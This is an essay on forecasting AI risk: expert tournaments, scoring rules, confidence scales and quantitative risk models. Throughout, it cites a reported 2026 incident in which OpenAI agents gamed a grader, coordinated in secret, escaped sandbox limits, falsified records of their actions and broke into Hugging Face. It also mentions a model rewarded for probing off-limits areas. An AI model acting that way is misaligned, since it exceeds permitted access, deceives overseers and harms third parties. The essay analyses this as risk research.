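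This is worse than the ice storm that makes many drivers crash on the same day, because an insurer can look up how often ice storms happen, while here the agents themselves produced the conditions that led the others to join. The extreme-value methods treat a larger deployment as more draws from the same distribution. But when agents can influence each other, running more of them at once can change the distribution, and testing a few isolated agents won't show how.

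The investigators' figures are estimates. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these agents ran on Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught a number of errors and expect there are more. But they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had over 90% of the relevant activity. The errors would have to be very large to make the agents look independent.

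Despite the break-in, aggregate forecasting may still be possible when agents interact, because OpenAI's later analysis found patterns that testers could use. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These were 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. A tester who knew this could have forecast much more trouble from unsolved exercises and long runs, without knowing which agent would start it.

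OpenAI also reviewed the training of the model responsible for most of the attack. Over one training run, the model increasingly probed off-limits parts of its environment, and it was sometimes rewarded for doing so. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate would have missed that rise. OpenAI did this analysis after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, so it doesn't show that anyone would have identified the right trend in advance.

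### Who saw it coming

The events of July could have been forecast in general terms but not in detail. Researchers had long known that systems trained to earn rewards will find ways to earn them without doing the task, and OpenAI's report on the break-in mentions the company's own work on the problem from a decade earlier. Anyone who had read that work could have made a sound outcome forecast that agents under pressure to pass tests would try to cheat, but not that the cheating would involve breaking into another company.

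Jones and colleagues included seeking power and escaping control in their 2025 forecasts, but they examined one answer at a time, so their method could not account for agents that recruit each other. METR came closer. It expected "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or control, to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, as quoted in Daily AI Bites' *METR Study*. METR was right about the direction, but its forecast was too general for OpenAI to work out which of its tests to worry about.

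In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she was "very wrong about" when the investigation began. She had assumed that only a few agents were involved, that reports of messages between them might be a misunderstanding, and that they had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She was also surprised by how readily agents helped each other and by their efforts to falsify the records of what they had done. Cotra studies this behaviour for a living, and she was guessing about an event that had already happened, after OpenAI's first announcement. Detailed forecasts made before July, with less information, would probably have been worse.

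Cotra expects that, within six months of the end of August 2026, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. People could partly check this forecast by testing agents in a simulated company, unlike her remark that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. One reader of her post suggested a less alarming interpretation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. The two views may lead to similar forecasts of how often agents will break rules when a task is impossible, but to different forecasts of what they would do once the task is finished.

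The most specific warnings were in OpenAI's own records. Agents had used an improvised message board since mid-May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using such a board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the test. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It shut the service down, fixed several weaknesses and restarted the hacking exercises on 7 July. Four days later, agents were attacking Hugging Face.

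OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood how significant the communication between agents was. They could hardly have forecast an attack on Hugging Face. But by 27 June, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and help each other move through its network. Pausing one test for a few days does very little harm compared with a break-in at another company, so a modest probability that the agents would do something worse would have been enough to justify a pause.

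## Whether probability estimates about AI can be trusted

By late June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have estimated the chance of further trouble from what their agents had already done. An estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 rests on much less evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no good way to justify them to a sceptic.

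### No precedent, no theory and no agreement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. In car insurance, the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

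A good theory can make it possible to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is far less well supported than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it doesn't help to estimate whether people would lose control of AI.

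Without precedents or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 specialists and superforecasters. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
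|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave figures of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The two groups had four months to discuss their reasons and were paid to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the reasons participants gave were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster.

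A question's wording can matter even more than who answers it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which the Institute asked American college graduates about the same risk. When they answered in percentages, their median was 2%. When the Institute gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was one in 30 million. The first figure is 600,000 times the second, so at least one must be badly wrong. Experts who have thought about the question for months may be less suggestible, but they too usually answer in percentages, which people seldom use for chances far below 1%.

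Modesty can also push estimates up. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Geologists put it at about one in 14,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors in these forecasts overestimate the risk, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive and set them aside, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

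### Exposing a bad forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain her estimate of a very small risk can't defend it by pointing to her record, because a record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates such risks. They consider two common ways of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better.

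Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

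These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. F may do worse just because her events were harder to predict. In a tournament, both would answer the same questions. They would also give the same answer to 99% of them, so luck on those questions would affect both scores equally.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, so what follows is a new calculation that keeps their other assumptions. Let ε be the lowest probability G will report, here 0.01, and let p be an event's true probability. When p is below ε, F's expected lead in log score is approximately

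p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

The average of this over all values of p from 0 to ε is ε/4. Only a fraction ε of the questions are of this kind, so F's average lead per question is ε²/4. The variance of the lead also happens to be about ε²/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions if her expected total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation:

Nε²/4 = 1.645√(Nε²/4)

For the log score, this gives N ≈ 10.8/ε², or about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and its variance is about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 8.1/ε², or about 81,000 questions. Both figures assume that the total lead follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true, but the number of questions is on the order of 100,000 for either score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are about a thousand times larger for the log score and ten million times larger for the Brier score.

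A set of 100,000 questions would be enough to expose G because about 1,000 of them would be about events with a true probability below 1%. G would give each of these events a 1% chance, so about ten would happen if G were right, but only about five would. If the organisers asked only about events this unlikely, about 1,000 questions would be enough.

Even 1,000 questions would be far too many for a test on catastrophes. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions on all subjects, and three years later 38 of them had been resolved. To test someone's estimates of extinction risk, the organisers would need hundreds of comparable events whose outcomes they could check. They could ask about unlikely coups and earthquakes instead, but someone who forecasts those well may still overestimate the danger from AI. The number of questions needed also grows quickly as the lowest probability a forecaster gives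 falls. To expose a forecaster who never went below 0.01%, the organisers would need about a billion ordinary questions, or 100,000 about events less likely than that. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against a record, though their thought experiment greatly exaggerates how hard it is to catch someone who overestimates small risks in general.

They also argue that scoring encourages high estimates. Anyone who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad log score if it happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of her range or, as a footnote puts it more exactly, the mean. Suppose she thinks there are two chances in three that the risk is 0.01% and one in three that it is 3%. The mean is about 1%, far above the 0.01% she considers most likely. But 1% is the right number for a single, final decision, for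 the same reason that the insurer should charge its mixed group of drivers for a 15% risk.

### Why people keep using numbers

Ezra Karger defends probability estimates about AI in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He helped to run a tournament in which both groups estimated such risks. He says that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever state the probability they have in mind. The tournament was meant to make such assumptions explicit, though Karger accepts that both groups could be wrong.

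Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people don't understand the numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, she called this optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. This shows that people can read the same number very differently, but also that numbers are useful, because nobody would have noticed the disagreement if Khan had said only that she was optimistic.

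Forecasts of unusual events can also improve as evidence comes in. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%. As the estimate rose, some newspapers and magazines were still telling readers that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and didn't have to wait decades to learn whether they were right.

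Some of the sceptics in a later study by the Institute thought a 1% risk was already high. One saw no difference in policy between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, because both were "too damn high". That is true only of precautions with an action threshold below 1%, and nobody can be sure that the true risk is as high as 1%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

That later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tried to find out why people disagree so much. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recruited through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an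 existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The remaining gap does not seem to be a misunderstanding, since the typical sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

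The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A negative finding would reassure those who were worried, while a positive one would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. But on average, the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points.

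Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's best questions were about research on aligning AI with human goals, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and AI causing harm by seeking power. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term effect on the economy or from its progress in many capabilities. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, although the agents were mainly trying to fool a marking program.

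Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work that matters to the economy. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to show which starting point is better.

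The Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general. The more informative result is that two groups of careful people can understand each other's arguments and still differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters can be graded on questions that resolve sooner, and on these they have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions resolved by September 2025. Four were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, including the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the specialists 24.6%.

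The superforecasters and specialists underestimated some technologies, but they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. They based that advice on the claim that trained forecasters usually beat specialists. Individual members of both groups were much more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than formulas that assumed no change or continued the current trend.

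The Institute's newer panel of experts was similarly cautious. In late 2025, its members forecast the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The error is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts expected about two, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

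In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best model at the time could handle tasks of an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts still put the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2050, if it comes this century. The Institute defines this as AI that can outdo top professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much. Since 2025, the experts and especially the superforecasters have raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040.

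Some forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey by a research group that tracks AI. The median forecasts were about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because people reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend.

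People who expect rapid change have also found its timing hard to predict. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development and soon surpass humans. During 2025, three of the project's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their forecasts for general AI to later dates, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Readers who treated the year in the scenario's title as a firm prediction were relying on the part of the forecast that the researchers changed most readily.

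### From capability to harm

If the people who forecast AI capabilities best had agreed about the danger, their estimates of it would deserve more weight, but in the tournament they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. This is weak evidence, since 38 questions on several subjects can't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well, and more questions will be resolved in 2030. But the study of sceptics and worriers gives a reason to expect the same result then, because both sides already assumed that very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about what goals it would have, how easily it could kill people and how well society would respond.

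Capability forecasts can also be accurate without showing much about AI's effects on the world. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams doesn't even show whether AI can replace workers. They do accept forecasts of capabilities and economic effects as a guide to less drastic policies, because forecasters can build a track record on those questions.

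AI behaviour is even harder to forecast than capability. A forecaster who had correctly predicted how good AI would be at hacking by July 2026 would have known that an attack on a company like Hugging Face was possible, but not that hundreds of agents would join in. Capability forecasts are most useful for deciding when to start looking for a danger. A laboratory that expected hacking ability to grow as slowly as the forecasts for Cybench implied would have started looking too late.

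Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that an estimate of the danger usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting alone wouldn't solve. If everyone were certain that we would deflect any large asteroid, the chance of being hit would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop watching for asteroids. With AI it is hard even to imagine a future without precautions, because companies make their products controllable for commercial reasons. Officials should ask for two probabilities, one assuming that they adopt a particular measure and one assuming that they don't, rather than treat probabilities as useless here, as the reader did. The threshold formula uses the difference between the two, which a single figure for the chance of doom doesn't provide.

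### Reporting confidence beside probability

A probability alone also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recommend also telling decision-makers how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

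They also say that little evidence could change people's beliefs about the risk. If they are right, there is little point in waiting for more. But the cruxes suggest that some findings could change people's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a worried participant who puts the risk at 25%. One answer, which she considers 20% likely, would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%. If she were considering a measure with an action threshold of 15%, waiting for the answer would be worthwhile, provided that the danger meanwhile was small. Waiting would be pointless if the threshold were 1%, because she would adopt the measure either way.

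Forecasters can become more confident in a forecast while barely changing it, so a reader who looks only at the predicted dates can miss the change in confidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) reports that the group's expected dates were only slightly earlier than before, but that it was somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had noticeably improved.

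Climate scientists have long reported likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives its authors a scale for each. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" means 10% or less. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. If the evidence doesn't support a probability, authors can state just their confidence in the finding.

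Forecasts about AI might look like this on the IPCC's system. The confidence ratings are only illustrative.

| Forecast | Probability | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent wrongly deletes files in a given task, judging by 5,000 trial runs on the hospital's own work | 3% | Robust | High | High |
| By 2030, AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 50% (median expert) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
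| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% to 20% | Limited | Low | Very low |

Even careful forecasters can mislabel their results. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct the first results it published from its expert panel, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked members what share of the panel would choose each outcome, then presented the answers as probabilities of the outcomes. If 30% of a panel thinks AI will transform society by 2040, the probability that it will isn't necessarily 30%.

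The main danger of a separate confidence scale is that people will read "very low confidence" as "very unlikely". An official who sees the last row of the table might conclude that she can ignore the risk of catastrophe until the evidence improves. But the low rating applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12%, so it gives her no more reason to rely on the low end of the range than on the high end.

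## What general risk models add to a forecast

Two forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% may disagree about one step on the way to it or about all of them, and the two figures don't show which. A risk model can show where they disagree because it traces a danger from its source to the harm and estimates each step separately. It can also help people choose a safeguard when nobody trusts the overall estimate. Engineers have used such models for decades, but Ziosi and colleagues find that their use for the most advanced AI has so far been limited.

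### How to build one

Suppose criminals try 20 times a year to break into a hospital's computers and hold its patients' records to ransom. They get into the network in 10% of attempts. Once inside, they lock the records and defeat the backup 5% of the time. The hospital should expect to lose its records

20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1

times a year, or once a decade.

In risk analysis, a hazard is a source of danger, and a pathway is the chain of events that leads from the hazard to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the research group SaferAI, describes several ways to draw pathways. One is an event tree, which starts with the event that sets off the chain and branches wherever events can go either way. For a theft of records, the tree starts with an attempted break-in and branches on whether the attackers get into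 the network, then on whether they take the records.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes, which it joins with "and" or "or". For the hospital to lose its records, the attackers must lock the live copy, which happens half the time, and the backup must fail. The backup fails if they delete it (8%) or if it was already faulty (2%). Together these make 10%, and half of that is the 5% in the calculation above. The tree also shows where the hospital is weakest, since a backup that nobody could reach from the network would reduce the 5% to 1%.

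Trees become awkward when one cause affects several steps. In a Bayesian network, arrows run from causes to effects, and analysts give each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose skilled gangs make a fifth of the attempts on the hospital. They get in 30% of the time and, once inside, take the records 17% of the time. Amateurs get in 5% of the time and then take the records 2% of the time. Averaged over everyone who tries, the chances are still 10% and 5%. But most of the people who get in are skilled, so the hospital should expect 0.22 losses a year, more than twice the 0.1 found by multiplying the averages. Analysts can also use the network to revise their estimates. If staff discover an intruder, the chance that a skilled gang is responsible rises from 20% to 60%, and the chance of losing the records rises from 5% to 11%.

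Few of these numbers can come from records when the danger is new, so analysts ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's procedure. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss each other's reasons and estimate again. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every input from the experts' ranges and calculates the total, repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

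### Why a change can be easier to estimate than a level

Now suppose AI doubles the attackers' chances at both steps. The expected number of losses rises fourfold:

20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.4

To see how far we can trust these figures, suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each of the three original inputs is within a factor of 3 of the truth. If all three were too low by that much, the total would be too low by a factor of 27. But independent errors partly cancel, because one estimate may be too high while another is too low. For k independent inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the total is uncertain by a factor of

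3^√k

With three inputs, this is about 7, so without AI the hospital might lose its records anywhere from once in 67 years to once in 18 months.

The fourfold increase depends only on how much AI improves the attackers' chances, because those three inputs appear in both totals and cancel out. If each doubling is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, the increase is probably between 2.3-fold and 7-fold. The analysts can therefore be fairly confident that AI at least doubles the danger, although they know very little about how large the danger is.

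This works only if both totals start from the same point. If one team estimated the losses without AI and another independently estimated the losses with it, and each total were uncertain by a factor of 7, the ratio of the two would be uncertain by a factor of about 15, which is too much to be sure that AI had increased the losses.

The inputs may also be connected. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the example of an AI system that is good at writing malicious software and therefore probably good at avoiding detection too. An analyst who underestimates one of these abilities will tend to underestimate the other. The table shows the effect on the hospital's losses without AI if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

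| Connection between the three inputs | Uncertainty of the total | Losses a year (90% range) | Average losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Factor of 7 | 0.015 to 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Partial (correlation of 0.5) | Factor of 15 | 0.007 to 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Complete | Factor of 27 | 0.004 to 2.7 | 0.7 |

The central estimate is 0.1 in every row, but the average rises because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. Someone who has to make a single, final decision should use the average, so ignoring the connections could lead her to spend far too little on protection. (If high values of one input tended to go with low values of another, the range would be narrower.)

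Jackson and colleagues say most current models treat their inputs as independent. One reason is the work involved, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be connected and ten have 45.

### SaferAI's model of AI-assisted cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each tries, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They divided the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts had to estimate the chance of success at each step for attackers who had completed the previous one, which avoids the mistake of multiplying averages.

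The researchers first estimated the damage without AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then linked the estimate's inputs to two tests of hacking ability, Cybench, which has 40 competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For tasks of increasing difficulty, they asked how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete the task.

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. The nine covered only one kind of attack, ransomware aimed at smaller businesses, which alone required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five imaginary experts. A human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

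In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. An imagined AI that could complete every task in both tests increased it significantly further. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more. All four inputs contributed to the increase, and AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference. AI systems have also become much better at hacking since October 2025.

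The uncertainty was large. For the ransomware attacks, the human experts' average estimate of the damage was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. The experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. Experts should give wider ranges when their guesses are further from everyone else's, but the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from other guesses averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert estimated that an input would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

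Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' figure for the increase in total damage could be more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues therefore think that results based on Claude's estimates may be too low. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and say they published them partly so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

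They deal with part of the correlation problem by taking all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about every step then produces some very high totals, which would be much rarer if each run mixed different experts' answers, as Bates did in his model of AI takeover.

### Estimating damage or testing a limit

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with one that Jackson and several others proposed earlier in 2026. SaferAI follows particular attacks from start to finish and estimates the yearly damage. Jackson's group starts with a limit that matters to a government or company and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled threat exceeds it. Going over the limit might require an audit or a pause in deployment. Their Bayesian network represents the wider system, including the defences, so analysts can see how a new safeguard changes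 the probability.

SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its calculations, so its model differs mainly in the question it is used to answer. A hospital deciding which safeguard to buy needs to know how attacks unfold, which SaferAI's model describes. A regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release mainly needs an estimate of the probability of exceeding the limit that is accurate close to the limit, even if the rest of the model is crude.

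The threshold network has its own weaknesses. Its arrows can't run in a circle, so it has difficulty representing how hospitals improve their defences after an attack and criminals then change their methods. It can also need many estimates. An event with three possible causes, each either present or absent, requires a probability for each of eight combinations, and an event with ten such causes requires 1,024 probabilities.

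People behind both proposals wrote the comparison, so it isn't independent. They expect the field to need several models, as climate science does, and say that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase our confidence. This is true if the models make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same few experts and the same tests of hacking ability, they may agree and all be wrong, much as separate teams of programmers make errors on the same difficult cases.

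### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers were the first to build risk models on a large scale. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which the engineer Norman Rasmussen directed. His team combined event trees and fault trees to trace how accidents could develop at two American plants. They estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in a single accident as a meteorite was, and such probabilities were uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way.

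The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, the group praised the method as an important advance but said it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty, partly because the data were thin and the statistics sometimes faulty. It also found that the summary described the study poorly. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

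Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. As Touzet and colleagues describe, the accident persuaded the industry that it needed models of how such failures combine. In 1988, the Commission asked plant operators to search their reactors for weaknesses, and most used Rasmussen's kind of analysis. In 1995, it adopted a policy of using such models more widely alongside its existing safety rules.

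We can now roughly check the 1975 estimate. Reactors around the world have since run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one meltdown at the estimated rate. The cores of five large reactors have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is at the edge of the study's range, though the study covered only two American designs. Three of the five melted after the same tsunami, which disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The study's headline number was therefore unreliable, and the study was most useful for showing engineers where to look for weaknesses.

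### Fixed requirements

American nuclear regulators consider probabilities, but they still require operators to show that a plant would survive a set list of severe accidents, such as the break of a major cooling pipe, even if an important safety system failed at the same time. This requirement applies however unlikely the accident is.

Touzet and colleagues find that all five safety-critical industries they examined combine estimates with fixed requirements. Aircraft makers estimate the probability of many hazards, but a plane must also be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Banks calculate how likely they are to lose a given amount, and regulators also test whether the banks would survive a severe recession.

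The mixture is very uneven in the other two industries. The US Navy doesn't accept probabilities when it certifies that a submarine is watertight, because inspectors can't verify them. Submarine engineers use probabilities mainly for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. In cybersecurity, Touzet and colleagues' main example of the fixed approach is a scoring system that ranks software flaws by how serious they are, with no pass or fail, and largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit them.

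Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs fixed requirements too, and that the probability of the most severe harms "must be zero". They concede that nobody can guarantee this for today's AI. Engineers can prove properties of a reactor from the laws of physics, but developers train AI systems without designing their internal logic. They therefore call for research on AI that can be proven safe.

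Governments and companies can impose some fixed requirements before that research is done. A hospital can require that no AI agent be able to delete its backups, and an inspector can check this without understanding how the agent works. Similarly, a nuclear plant's containment building limits the damage from a meltdown whatever caused it. These rules are less reliable if the agent can find a way around the barrier, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

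### Dangers missing from the list

A model can include only the dangers that someone thought of. Because general-purpose AI can do so many things, Jackson and colleagues suspect that current models cover only a fraction of the ways it could cause harm, so the models' totals may be lower bounds. But a model that omits half the dangers could still produce too high a total if it exaggerates the rest.

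All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with people who choose to attack someone. In the break-in at Hugging Face, seven months after SaferAI published the scenarios, hundreds of AI agents attacked the company although nobody had told them to.

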